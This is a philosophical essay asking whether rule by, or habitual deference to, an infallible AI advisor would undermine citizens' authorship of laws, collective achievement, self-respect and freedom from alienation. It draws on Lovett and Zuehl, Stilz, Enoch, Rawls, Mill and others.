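On Lovett and Zuehl's account, citizens under AI rule would not author any of their laws, even if they were delighted with every one. The two discuss a similar case, a legislature of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. Its defenders might say that everyone else would have voted for the same laws if better informed. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a law expresses people's actual will only if that will helped to produce it, and the same applies to laws that an AI makes on its own. Sharing the ruler's goals is not enough either. When the US Army helped to liberate France, the privates presumably wanted this as much as the generals did, but they could not have decided together to invade Belgium instead.

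Could citizens author a system of AI rule by voting for it? Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru whose policies are far better than those of politicians. The politicians copy its proposals until one of them departs from its guidance, with bad results, and the outraged public votes in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. Slater compares this to an employer who tells an assistant to make decisions she would normally make herself. The assistant does nothing wrong by making them, even important ones. But the employer has not made them, and she might feel that something is missing even if she would have decided the same way every time.

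Lovett and Zuehl's account gives the same result. They consider a small society whose elders decide everything but would lose power at once if people stopped supporting them. Its members author the elders' rule, but not the elders' decisions. Stilz's condition is easier to meet. If a people were jointly committed to AI rule, the AI's laws would apparently reflect their own judgment about how and by whom they should be governed. Their grandchildren pose a difficulty, because they would have no vote with which to undo the arrangement. Even if they sincerely affirmed it, only the founders would have made it.

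A regular vote on whether to keep the AI would help, though the system would no longer be pure AI rule. Slater mentions a vote every fifty years and declines to say how often is enough, but he insists that a people cannot authorize its government once and for all. The interval matters because authorship comes in degrees. A vote every fifty years gives citizens some authorship of the system, and a vote on each budget could give them authorship of the budgets.

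Under a default with veto, people can sometimes author a law by doing nothing. A musician who rests for sixteen bars is playing her part if she knows the piece and comes in when she should. Likewise, citizens can jointly intend to let the advised budget pass if they have read it, want it, and would turn out to reject a budget they did not want. Other citizens stay at home because they don't know there is a budget, so a lack of opposition is no better evidence of agreement than of inattention. Lovett and Zuehl hold that politically apathetic people miss out on the good of self-government, and a default makes apathy easy.

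The free vote looks best for authorship, but authorship also brings responsibility. Slater relies on the philosopher Ben Colburn's account, in which people who author their lives are liable for the consequences of their choices. Voters who choose a worse health budget today can usually say that they did not know how it would turn out. With an infallible advisor they would know, and they would be responsible for the 10,000 deaths in a way that people are not responsible for the results of an honest mistake.

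Citizens' authorship of a law might be worse than worthless if the law is morally bad. Lovett and Zuehl think people can author a bad decision, but they are open to the view that a morally bad life is worse for being self-authored. If it is, they say, self-government can be regrettable when people use it to make objectionable decisions. Stilz holds that individuals and peoples have a right to decide only within limits set by justice. So neither account clearly supports a free vote that ends in a serious injustice. Both give more support to a people's choice of a somewhat worse budget, such as one that keeps a few well-loved local hospitals open but makes waiting times modestly longer.

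### Does a client author the contract her lawyer drafted?

Habitual adoption of the advice is the hard case because citizens still vote and their votes cause the law. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, disagreement reduces how much self-government a society can achieve, because only the winners author a disputed law. If everyone votes for the advised budget, nobody loses. Citizens who always followed the advice would then author their laws more fully than the citizens of any real democracy, provided that their votes expressed their own intentions.

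A woman agrees to sell her house to a neighbor at a certain price and asks a lawyer to draft the contract. She is the sale's author, although she wrote none of the words. Another client tells the lawyer to sell whatever she ought to sell to whoever ought to have it, and signs the papers unread. She is bound by them, but it would be strange to say she authored the terms, since she decided only to trust her lawyer.

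Citizens with an infallible advisor seem closer to the second client. An ordinary lawyer takes the client's aims as given, but the advisor also knows which outcomes are better, so it can supply the aims as well as the means. Even so, the aims may still be the citizens' own. If a friend persuades me to give money to a hospital, I am still the author of the gift. Similarly, citizens might learn from the advisor that money should move from city hospitals to rural clinics, come to want this, and vote for it together. Their intention began with advice, as many intentions do, but it is still theirs and it causes the law.

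Citizens have a good claim to have authored these laws only if their consent depends on what the laws say. Suppose two newspaper editors each have a writer who never makes a mistake. One editor reads every article and would stop a libelous one. The other approves them unread. Over thirty years neither rejects anything, yet the first is more fully responsible for the paper's contents. Two electorates could differ in the same way. In one, people read the budget and would refuse to pass a law enslaving a minority, whoever recommended it. In the other, they would pass anything the advisor recommended. Since the advisor never recommends slavery, the two electorates have identical voting records, but only the first has a good claim to have authored its laws.

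An electorate that always agrees with the advisor may find it hard to stay like the first one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorization among people who are roughly equals, and that the authorization would become unconditional if an AI shaped political decisions, for "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" Nobody is qualified to resist it on the merits of the health budget, but citizens still have to judge whether the advisor has an answer to a given question, and whether they would rather decide it themselves even if the result might be worse. Citizens who keep asking these questions are still deciding how far to defer, even if they usually defer.

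There is another problem that reading the budget would not solve. Lovett and Zuehl say that authors need several options that they see as decent. If everyone knows that every other budget would cost thousands of lives, citizens may see only one decent option, and this would reduce their authorship under a free vote just as much as under habitual adoption. I find it hard to believe that knowledge could do this by itself. -

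A man who learns that all but one of the mushrooms in his basket are poisonous still chooses to eat the safe one. The reluctant engineer's case differs because someone made his alternative terrible to control him.

### How much do citizens have to understand?

In an ordinary democracy, voters' ignorance threatens their authorship of the laws. Lovett (2020) argues that if voters are as ignorant, irrational and malleable as many political scientists believe, they do not know the outcomes of their political choices and are open to problematic kinds of influence, so they miss much of the value of governing themselves. An infallible advisor would remove much of that ignorance. Voters would know what each health budget would do, and could intend its results instead of hoping for them.

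Slater thinks that people can authorize only what they are sufficiently informed about. In his view, people who know nothing about a policy or the reasons for it cannot be responsible for it. He concludes that the public cannot authorize the decisions of a black-box AI, whose workings nobody can follow. He thinks it is enough if some people can follow the explanation of a decision, since they can explain it to the others, and a vote can then ratify the decision.

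This seems right about the content of a law and its main purpose, but too strict about the calculations behind it. A client should know what a contract commits her to and why she wants it, but she need not know the case law. Similarly, voters need not follow the epidemiology behind a health budget, as long as they know what it would do and why they want it. It would be different if a law moved every town's market day to Thursday, and the advisor were right that this was best but nobody could grasp why. Citizens would know what they were voting for and that there was a good reason for it, but not what the reason was. They would have authored a decision to trust the advisor more than a decision about markets.

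Public debate would suffer too if most laws were like this. *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy* (Neufeld, 2019) also builds on Bratman's theory, but it links full political autonomy to citizens' reasoning together about the rules they impose on one another. Everyone can accept "the advisor recommends it" as a reason, but it is the same reason for every law, so it gives citizens little to reason about together.

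Slater makes the demand easier to meet by treating autonomy as a feature of a people's life over time, so a people can be autonomous without authorizing every detail. Citizens could study the advice on health, war and taxation, and accept the advice on minor matters, such as market days, without studying it.

### Can a people achieve anything if the AI does the work?

Donahue's Collective Moral Achievement Objection to AI rule is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, adequate opportunity to develop "a record of meaningful moral achievement". He considers this a fundamental flaw, however good an AI becomes at identifying correct decisions. The idea has some appeal, since a country whose citizens campaigned against slavery and voted to abolish it has an achievement to its credit that it would lack if a wise king had abolished it by decree.

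It is unclear whose good this is. Lovett and Zuehl reject theories that give the people a will separate from its members' wills, because they find it mysterious how such a group's autonomy would benefit any individual. The same question arises for a collective record of achievement. The best answer is probably that the achievement is joint, like the quartet's music, and belongs to the citizens who took part and not to their descendants, though the descendants may be proud of it.

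Citizens could not claim the AI's achievements as their own either. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that accomplishments such as AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol are directly attributable to AI systems themselves. If so, a just legal code that an AI wrote and enacted would presumably be the AI's achievement too. The engineers might deserve credit for building the AI, but that would be their achievement and not the whole people's.

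Citizens who habitually adopt the advice keep more room for moral achievement than they would under AI rule. Discovering what is right is only part of that achievement, and often the easier part, since people frequently know what they ought to do and don't do it. If city voters approve a budget that moves money from their own hospitals to rural clinics, they have learned from the advice that this is right, but their sacrifice is no smaller, and they can take credit for making it. Donahue's objection is therefore much stronger against AI rule, which takes the decision away from citizens, than against citizens who follow good advice.

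Even under AI rule, a people could achieve things outside the law, such as by caring for refugees or giving blood. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter notes that automation at work may remove some opportunities for achievement without reducing the total. Donahue's claim that the opportunities left under AI rule would be inadequate therefore holds only if lawmaking is hard to replace. This is plausible for achievements such as abolishing slavery, since volunteers cannot repeal a law.

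The objection is least convincing when other people suffer from the failures. A surgeon who turned down a safer robot so that she could have a record of achievement would be behaving badly, and her patients' deaths would not become part of the achievement. Similarly, voters who freely choose the advised health budget may achieve something without making the outcome worse, but if they choose the other budget and 10,000 people die, they have no moral achievement to set against the deaths. Only the value of having had the opportunity to achieve something could justify that loss, and citizens who habitually adopt the advice have such an opportunity too, because they could always vote the other way.

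Unerring advice does not give citizens the chance to work out the answer. Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, asks whether superhuman AI undermines the value of human achievements, as Lee suggested when he retired from professional Go. In politics, citizens could keep some of that value by debating the health budget and reaching a provisional decision before the advisor published its recommendation. They would then compare the two and adopt the advised budget if their own was worse. This would take time, and the debate might feel like a mere exercise because the advisor already had the answer, but citizens could work things out for themselves without their mistakes harming patients.

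## Does depending on an unerring advisor damage citizens' self-respect?

Citizens who draft their own health budget before seeing the advisor's may find, year after year, that theirs was worse. This could damage their self-respect, their secure sense of being competent agents whose judgment and claims count. Giving up the vote altogether could damage it more.

People who raise this worry may mean quite different things. Losing political power might signal to citizens that they are inferior. It might mean they are treated as people to look after, without claims of their own. Or it might make them passive, leaving them less to respect in themselves. An advisor that never errs weakens some of these worries much more than others.

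### Inferior to whom?

The best-known argument that equal political liberty supports self-respect comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Rawls describes self-respect as the conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to do so. Both depend partly on how other people see us, so a society needs some public mark of status. If that mark were income, one person could gain status only if another lost it. Basic liberties are a better mark because everyone can have the same ones. Rawls concludes that self-respect in a just society rests on equal liberties, including the vote, and that accepting a lesser share would be humiliating because it would publicly establish one's inferiority.

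The philosopher Jason Brennan once held a similar view and called the vote "a badge of equal personhood", but he gave it up in his book *Against Democracy*. In an excerpt, Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Politics Is Not a Poem* (2016), he calls such arguments "semiotic" because they concern what giving or withholding power expresses, whether or not democracy is fair or works well. He replies that people could attach a different meaning to the vote. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Expressive Meaning of Democracy*, he imagines that governments everywhere give citizens a red scarf at eighteen as a sign of full membership, and that one government refuses scarves to gay people. They would have good reason to protest, but if red dye turned out to be poisonous, the right response would be to choose another sign. Similarly, he argues, if unequal voting produced much better government, people should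 stop treating the vote as a badge and think of it as something like a plumbing license. Even if unequal voting were inherently insulting, better government might still be worth it.

Brennan is right that a message alone can't justify many deaths when people could learn to send a different one. But his comparison of a vote to a scarf leaves out that only the vote gives someone power over others, so the complaint from relational equality would remain even if nobody felt insulted.

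This dispute matters less than one might expect when the advisor is infallible, because both sides have unequal votes in mind. One theorist whom Brennan quotes says it is insulting to be told that one deserves fewer rights to take part "than some others". Under AI rule, all citizens have the same rights to take part. Rawls himself thinks that limits on political liberty are easier to justify when they fall on everyone equally. If such a limit is unnecessary and no human agency imposes it, he writes, the arrangement is to that extent "irrational rather than unjust". AI rule may well be irrational in this sense, since habitual adoption would save the same 10,000 lives a year and let everyone keep the vote, but being irrational is a different fault from humiliating people.

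AI rule would still express the idea that a machine judges policy better than any human being, but that idea is true and everyone already knows it. Rawls objects to caste societies partly because they use false beliefs about a natural order to reconcile people to a low rank. Citizens who accept that the advisor knows best hold no such false belief, unless they also infer that it has a natural right to govern.

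### What chess players lose to engines

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any grandmaster. Millions of people still play chess, and knowing that a phone would have won faster doesn't make a club player less proud of winning a hard game.

Rawls's theory helps to explain why. He thinks people need at least one group whose members value what they do, in activities suited to their abilities, and that the absolute level of achievement is irrelevant. Shame also depends on what a person is trying to be. Someone who never hoped to be a musician isn't ashamed of playing no instrument, and few citizens ever hoped to judge public policy perfectly. The advisor might even strengthen the second part of self-respect, confidence in one's ability to achieve one's aims, because voters who want fewer patients to die could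 find out which budget would achieve that.

Some people would be worse off. A politician or campaigner whose life's work was to understand health policy better than others might feel as Lee Sedol did when he retired from Go. The advisor would also make it easier to compare citizens with one another, as chess engines have done for human players now that websites use them to grade an amateur's every move. Two neighbors who disagree about hospitals can now each think the other is mistaken, but the advisor's verdicts might show that one had been right in eight years out of ten and the other in two. This is a bigger problem if citizens debate the budget before the advice appears than if the AI simply rules, because under AI rule nobody has to put an opinion on record. Secret ballots would help, but people would still reveal their opinions in open debate.

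Chess players ban engines during a game because they share the aim of what Rawls calls "a good play of the game", which needs roughly evenly matched sides. An engine's winning move would spoil it. That doesn't justify ignoring an infallible advisor in politics, because lawmaking has a different purpose. Rawls says that a citizen's first interest in government is just and effective legislation, and voters who refused help with the health budget for the sake of a good contest would be risking other people's lives. But chess does show that people can be hopelessly outclassed and keep their self-respect. So depending on the advisor doesn't mark citizens as inferior if it surpasses everyone equally and no operator has special power over it.

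### Claims on a ruler that is always right

A citizen could be nobody's inferior and still be only a recipient of good treatment. In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) asks readers to imagine Nowheresville, a world much like ours whose people are as kind as one could wish but have no rights. Good treatment there is always a gift, so people who don't receive it may be disappointed, but it doesn't occur to them that they have been wronged. Feinberg thinks they lack the practice of making claims, which supports self-respect as much as anything does. He suggests that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims".

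In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls (1985) later made a related idea part of his account of citizenship, writing that citizens of a democracy regard themselves as "self-originating sources of valid claims". Their claims have weight without being derived from their duties to society or their place in a hierarchy. He contrasts them with slaves, whom a slave society does not count as sources of claims at all.

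AI rule would be a kind of Nowheresville, Feinberg's imagined society whose citizens have no rights, if the AI treated every benefit as a favor. In one version of Nowheresville, people make contracts and marry but owe all their obligations to a sovereign, so a man who breaks his promise to his wife wrongs only the sovereign. But an AI government could give each patient a legal right to an operation within six weeks. The hospital would then owe the operation to the patient, and she could take it to court if it kept her waiting longer.

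Rights would still matter under a ruler that never errs and ensures that people get what they are due. Hospitals would still make mistakes, and rights do more than correct mistakes. Feinberg points out that the holder of a right can choose whether to exercise it and can release the other person from the duty. A patient entitled to an operation might give up her place to a sicker neighbor or decide against having it. Only she can claim or waive the operation, even if the AI can determine exactly what she is owed.

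Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a set of class notes on Feinberg, raises the objection that being able to criticize others might be enough for self-respect, even without the power to make claims. This is plausible under an ordinary king, whose subjects can keep their pride by saying what they think of him. It is much less plausible under an infallible AI, because anyone who called its budget bad would be wrong and would know it. Claims avoid this problem because a ruler that never erred would recognize every valid claim people had under its laws.

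Even an unerring advisor could not be trusted to judge citizens' claim to govern themselves. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls's citizens think they have a right to equal consideration in settling the principles that govern their society. Suppose that citizens living under AI rule say they want to decide the health budget themselves. The AI can listen and reply, but nothing changes unless it agrees. Their claim is about the worth of a way of making decisions, which is outside the AI's competence. AI rule therefore gives the final decision on self-government to a system with no special authority on the subject.

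The idea of standing can't show by itself that citizens have a valid claim to decide, because that depends on what deciding is worth. But under AI rule citizens could never enforce such a claim, even if the AI honored all their others, and that counts against AI rule. This objection doesn't apply to habitually adopting the AI's advice, because citizens can take the decision back at the next vote.

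### Who bears the weight of a right decision?

Even a person who gets everything she is owed may feel that nobody has taken her seriously. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if human experts agree that the decisions are correct. People are entitled to "recognition respect", the respect due to anyone as a person. Susienka thinks this requires a human to take responsibility for the decision and to appreciate what it will mean for the life of the person affected. In her view an AI cannot do that, partly because it doesn't share human vulnerability. Giving everyone an AI judge would therefore still deny them recognition respect, even though it would treat them all the same.

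Her main examples are judges and doctors, and the argument is convincing for them. A man facing life in prison has good reason to want to be sentenced by someone who understands what prison is. The argument is less convincing for laws, because voters seldom meet the people their decisions affect. Most of those who chose a worse health budget would never learn the names of the patients who died because of it. The argument therefore supports having human doctors explain and take responsibility for treatment decisions, which an AI government could require, more than it supports having human lawmakers.

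The argument does have some force in lawmaking. Even the best budget leaves some people without the drug they need. Under habitual adoption, citizens who had read the budget could tell such a person that they knew it would leave him without the drug and voted for it anyway, because every alternative was worse. Nobody could tell him this under AI rule. This is a reason for citizens to vote for the advised budget knowing its consequences, but not a reason to vote for a different one. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not forbid AI judges for people who want them, such as those who have suffered from biased human judges.

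She also thinks that people who hand over decisions harm themselves. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, she argues that citizens whose input seems to make no difference lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Giving them the power to overrule the AI may not help much, because they will be reluctant to use it. If the AI is infallible, though, that reluctance is often sensible and doesn't show that people have stopped caring. Whether they would stop caring depends on how relying on the AI affects them over time.

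### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He examines the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He grants this despot good laws, honest officials and light taxes, noting that only an "all-seeing" ruler could provide them, and asks what sort of people his subjects would become. Mill argues that most people take the trouble to think about practical matters only if their thinking may have some effect, so subjects with no say in public affairs would stop informing themselves about them. Their sympathies would also shrink, because people stop caring about a country when they have nothing to do for it. They would attend to their comforts and amusements, and the nation would decline.

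Mill's argument combines at least three claims. The first is that people under a despot are passive by definition, since they exercise no will over their common affairs. That is also true of AI rule, but it only restates the loss of authorship. The second is that a passive people is in danger from its next ruler. Mill thought the mild despotism of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius, but an infallible AI that stays in power has no bad successor. The third is that people without power become dull and selfish. This is a factual prediction, so an advisor that is never wrong about facts could tell citizens whether it is true.

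The advisor's ranking of health budgets leaves out effects on character, but citizens could ask it separately how fifty years of AI rule would change them. It might forecast that their grandchildren would be incurious and indifferent to their neighbors. Since the forecast would be correct, citizens would have a strong reason to keep the vote, though they would still have to judge how many lives keeping it was worth. Or the advisor might forecast that people would raise families, run clubs and argue about the news much as before. Mill's argument would then give them no reason to refuse AI rule. Either way, his argument concerns only democracy's instrumental value.

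There are reasons to accept the more optimistic forecast. Mill concedes that a despot who allowed a free press, local self-government and elected councils would remove much of the harm of despotism. He doubts that this could last, because public opinion would sooner or later oppose the despot, who would have to give way or suppress it. Under an infallible AI, much of that opposition would never form, since nobody could think its laws mistaken, although people who lost out by a law might still resent it. Mill also seems to underestimate how much people will think even when they have no prospect of influence. Chess players, for example, study positions that matter to nobody else. Rawls, who otherwise follows Mill closely here, says that the effort citizens put into forming political views is enjoyable in itself, whatever they stand to gain.

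But if Mill is right about what makes people think, keeping the vote may not be enough. Citizens who always adopt the advice have little more reason to study a budget than citizens who cannot vote, because the same budget will pass whether they study it or not. They need questions whose outcome their thinking can still change.

Recent work on AI and public opinion suggests how an advisor might help. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss systems that collect people's views in their own words and summarize where those views agree and where they cannot be reconciled. They want citizens to recognize themselves in the summary and to reconsider their opinions in light of other people's. They compare these summaries to a compass and warn against making them binding, because a people has no definite will for a machine to discover until some procedure shapes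 it.

That reason doesn't apply to the advisor's health budget, but it does apply to the question of how much a people wants to decide for itself. Citizens' own thinking would still have an effect on that question, and an advisor could lay out their conflicting views and leave them to settle it. Under AI rule they would have no such decision to make, so Mill's worry is most serious under that arrangement. How serious it is depends on a forecast that only the advisor could make with certainty.

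## Can people be alienated from laws that are right but not their own?

Someone living under AI rule could have every legal right she is owed, be nobody's inferior and agree that each law is the best one available. She might still feel that the laws have nothing to do with her. Philosophers would call her alienated, meaning that she cannot see the laws and institutions she lives under as her own. Alienation looks like a promising objection to rule by an infallible AI, because people can complain of it without finding fault with the laws.

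### Feeling estranged and being estranged

Alienation can be understood subjectively, as a feeling of estrangement, or objectively, as standing in the wrong relation to one's institutions, whatever one feels about them. The philosopher David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, attributes the subjective conception to John Christman and prefers a more objective one, on which alienation depends on whether a person's own values determine what happens to her. Forst's conception in *Noumenal Alienation* is also objective. He explains alienation as a loss or denial of autonomy and treats slavery as a paradigm case of social alienation. A slave suffers that loss even if he has grown fond of the estate. Conversely, a voter who wrongly believes that the last election was stolen may feel estranged from laws that he helped to make.

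People who raise the alienation objection think citizens would be right to feel estranged, so removing the feeling would only hide the problem. If alienation were only a feeling, it would be a side effect of AI rule like any other. The advisor could forecast how many people would have it, and the government could try to reduce it, for example by writing to citizens in a friendlier tone. The objection therefore depends on the objective form of alienation, and those who raise it have to explain what is wrong with the relation between citizens and an AI that governs them perfectly.

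Contentment under AI rule might be an adaptive preference, like that of the fox in the fable who decides he never wanted the grapes he couldn't reach. Enoch argues that such preferences lack autonomy when injustice helped cause them. To dismiss the contentment of people raised under AI rule on this ground, one would first have to show that denying them a vote was unjust, which is the point in dispute.

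### A world of our own making

Lechterman briefly reports the argument that policies under AI rule would not come from our own agency, so we would "reasonably find ourselves alienated" from the world they create. Voting lets us see our social world as something we made, but we could not fully see ourselves in a world ruled by AI, even if it reliably served our interests. The word "reasonably" makes this a claim about objective alienation.

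But people live comfortably with many things they did not make. Hardly anyone feels alienated from the rules of English grammar, for example, though no living person decided on them. Stilz offers a reason why laws are different. She argues that a state exists only as long as its citizens obey its laws, pay its taxes and cooperate with its officials, so it is not a separate agency standing over them. They can do this willingly, as a shared project, or because somebody forces them to. Following Hegel, she thinks that for people to be free, institutions must protect their basic rights, and the people who keep those institutions going must experience what they do as an expression of themselves.

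Stilz compares a citizen with a tourist. If Argentina annexed Brazil and governed it equally well, a tourist who benefits from Brazilian law would have no reason to mind, but a Brazilian who valued the project that she and her fellow citizens had built would mind a great deal. Albert Einstein reportedly took the tourist's view of his own state and compared his allegiance to dealings with a life insurance company.

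This theory leaves some room for AI rule because it does not tie alienation closely to the vote. Stilz cites Ireland as a case of lasting alienation, although Irish voters elected members of the British Parliament from 1801 until independence in 1922. She also thinks that people can sincerely affirm a state that is not fully democratic, provided that it protects their basic rights and leaves them free to form and express dissenting views. Citizens who affirmed AI rule under those conditions would still help sustain their institutions by paying taxes, serving on juries and reporting crimes. If machines collected the taxes and policed the streets, the state would no longer need this cooperation, which on Stilz's theory is more worrying than the loss of the vote.

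People might refuse to affirm even a perfect AI. Stilz distinguishes two kinds of refusal. The wife of a former alcoholic may understandably be unable to value the marriage, although her husband is now sober and loving. Stilz thinks the same of colonized peoples whose rulers have reformed. Scottish and Québécois separatists have no comparable history of oppression, so she would take their alienation seriously but give it less weight. Resentment of an AI that had never wronged anybody would be of this weaker kind.

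Critics doubt that the feeling should matter so much. David Miller objects that requiring a people to affirm its regime leads to a form of voluntarism, in which a government's authority depends on what its subjects happen to will. *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) argues that Stilz is inconsistent about how much it matters that people do not want to do politics with a particular group. Stilz has a partial answer, because she requires affirmation by a wide majority, not each person's consent. But it would be odd if a perfect AI's rule were illegitimate just because most people rejected it for no reason they could give. They need a reason, and Enoch's work supplies a better one than the feeling itself.

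### The daughter who won't pass the salt

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, develops the distinction for politics. A person has autonomy as non-alienation when her life accords with her deep commitments, and autonomy as sovereignty when she has the last word.

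Suppose, he writes, that his daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass the salt at dinner. He understands the risk, but it is his body and he wants the salt. Her refusal doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, so he is not alienated, but it does violate his sovereignty, because the decision was his to make. A person can also be alienated while remaining sovereign. A man who is deeply committed to his diet and gives in to a dessert has made the decision himself, but he has acted against what he cares about most.

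People do not always have to make a decision themselves to avoid being alienated from it. Doctors may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because she would have agreed to it. The same transfusion is much harder to justify if the patient is a devout Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it. Neither patient has decided anything, so the difference lies in whether the treatment fits her deep commitments.

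An AI could therefore keep citizens who never voted from being alienated, as long as its laws fitted their deepest commitments. For many people, the laws would fit fairly well. Someone who cares above all that sick people get treated has more reason to recognize her values in the health budget the AI advises than in the deadlier one that voters would have chosen. A free vote can itself be alienating in this sense, because an electorate that wants to save lives but votes for the deadlier budget resembles the man with the dessert.

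However well a decision fits a person's commitments, that fit does not give them sovereignty over it. If a decision is mine and I have made it, it is irrelevant that I would have decided differently under better conditions. Enoch applies this to politics. He grants that matching everyone's deep commitments would count in a regime's favor, but a dictatorship that did so while giving its subjects no say would be "still very much a dictatorship". In his terms, the argument that Lechterman reports is mainly about sovereignty, although it is called alienation, because citizens whose good laws suit them perfectly but don't come from them still lack a say.

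The salt example suggests that sovereignty matters even when the other party is always right. The father doesn't dispute his daughter's medical opinion and objects even though she is right, so his objection can't be a disguised fear that she is wrong. This is some evidence against a possibility that Enoch leaves open, that sovereignty matters only because it usually accompanies non-alienation. If that were true, nobody would have reason to want the last word once the laws were sure to fit them.

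The example is much weaker evidence about health budgets, because the salt goes on the father's own food, whereas voters who choose a worse budget choose it for everyone. In a democracy, citizens also share the last word, so no single voter has it. The comparison therefore supports a people's claim against an outside ruler better than it supports one citizen's claim to overrule the needs of another. Enoch allows that other values may outweigh autonomy, perhaps systematically.

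### Laws that fit because people chose them

Even if the laws fit citizens' commitments and citizens keep the last word, they may still lack something. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks it also matters whether a person's own control explains what they do. He imagines that he keeps kosher but sometimes weakens at the sight of bacon. The cafeteria owner knows that diners tend to pick what is at eye level, so she puts the bacon lower down. He keeps his sovereignty, because he can still take the bacon, and he is not alienated, because he eats as his religion requires. Yet something is wrong, because the owner's arrangement of the shelves, rather than his own control, explains much of why he ate as he did.

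He compares this to archery. If a highly skilled archer hits the bullseye by a fluke, she has not fully succeeded as an archer, because her skill does not explain the hit. Similarly, full autonomy requires that a person's life fit her commitments because she was in control.

A default with veto is open to this objection. One of Enoch's examples is a pension plan that enrolls workers unless they opt out, and the advised budget would become law in much the same way. The budget might suit citizens' values exactly, but if it passed because few people bother to oppose anything, the default would explain the result better than their values would. Publishing advice avoids this problem if citizens vote for the advised budget because they want what it will achieve, since their own choice then explains why the law fits their commitments. Enoch similarly accepts that someone can choose a savings plan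 autonomously after asking experts.

If citizens habitually vote for what the AI recommends, they can have both things Enoch values, which are sovereignty and laws that fit their own commitments. AI rule can provide at most the fit. This is a real advantage of keeping the vote, and it involves no loss of life. But it gives citizens no reason to vote for a worse budget, since doing so would preserve their sovereignty but spoil the fit.

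### A citizen whose deepest belief is mistaken

An infallible advisor recommends the best laws, but these may not match what a particular citizen holds dear. Ruth, for example, belongs to a church that teaches that the dead must be buried whole to rise again. The advisor recommends a law that lets hospitals take organs from anyone who dies. It says that the dead lose nothing and that hundreds of patients a year would live. It has taken believers' distress into account but still advises against exempting them, because too many people would claim the exemption.

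Ruth, like everyone else, knows that the advisor is right, so she can't keep believing that the law would keep her from the resurrection without doubting the advisor. But a commitment can outlast the belief that first supported it. Ruth promised her dying mother a proper burial in the family grave beside her. She has spent forty years washing and dressing the congregation's dead, and she met nearly all her friends there. The law conflicts with the life she has made, and knowing that it is right doesn't change that. Enoch says that even if it is rational to reject Christian Science without reservation, there is still some reason to respect a Christian Scientist's autonomy. So a person can be objectively alienated from a law that she knows to be correct.

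An explanation might reconcile her to the law if it started from something else she believed. Her church presumably also teaches people to give to those in need, and she could come to think of her organs as a last gift to a stranger. But nobody can make a gift of what the hospital will take regardless, so the explanation might bring her to share the law's purpose while strengthening her wish that the decision were hers. It might also do no good. Stilz observes that some colonized peoples remained alienated long after their rulers had begun to address their grievances. In Hawaii, American plantation owners overthrew the monarchy in 1893, and it took decades for the people to affirm American rule, with 93% of voters supporting statehood.

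A default with veto would give Ruth a vote that she would almost certainly lose. She wants a veto of her own, which in practice means an exemption. This would restore her sovereignty over her own body, to which she has a stronger claim than any voter has over a health budget. But some patients would die waiting for organs. The advisor judges outcomes apart from how people decide, so its ranking arguably leaves out the value of Ruth having the last word. If so, her neighbors could accept everything it told them and still vote to exempt her, whereas an AI that ruled only by that ranking would have no reason to exempt her.

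If her neighbors refuse, there may be no way to reconcile Ruth to the law. Stilz does not think this makes the law illegitimate, because everyone has a duty to support some reasonably just state. In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she says that small or scattered minorities can be required to cooperate despite their alienation, since they could not run their own institutions. Ruth could get the same answer from a perfect AI.

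Having a vote may still make Ruth's defeat easier to accept. Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would rather decide with them and sometimes lose. If the dean overruled the department, she would feel disrespected even if he imposed the candidate she had wanted. Ruth could feel the same about her fellow citizens, provided she regards them as colleagues of a sort. If she sees them as strangers who outvote her church every time, she may find it easier to accept the law from a machine. Either way, she is alienated from what the law requires, so her case counts against AI rule only to the extent that AI rule denies her a hearing among people who could decide otherwise.

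### Have most citizens lost this already?

Many people in large democracies already feel that politics has nothing to do with them. The Forethought newsletter reader mentioned earlier thinks that most of them have no real power to lose. Another reader infers that, in a country with so many voters, democracy is better than dictatorship mainly because it governs better. If they are right, democracy would not have that advantage over an infallible AI, and most citizens would lose no real power under AI rule.

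Present alienation is bad, and we should reduce it instead of making it permanent. But reform also has drawbacks, and this reply doesn't answer the readers' point that most people seem to manage perfectly well without political power.

Stilz's more interesting answer is that people can value an institution without taking much part in it. She skips faculty meetings and cannot name all the deans, yet she would be upset if her university merged with another, even if her job stayed the same. She suggests that citizens are attached to their state in the same way and that a foreign occupation would reveal it. She is probably right about occupation, but it is less clear that this helps here, since a country under AI rule would keep its name, borders and people. Someone who would fight an invader might do nothing to defend the right to vote on hospital spending.

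The best response relies on the objective form of alienation. A citizen who ignores politics may feel as estranged from it as she would under AI rule, but in a democracy she can return to it. If the government closed her local hospital, she could join a campaign with thousands of others, and together they might win. Under AI rule she could protest, but she and her neighbors could not decide the matter, however many of them agreed. The readers overlook this power to act with others because they count only her separate effect on the result.

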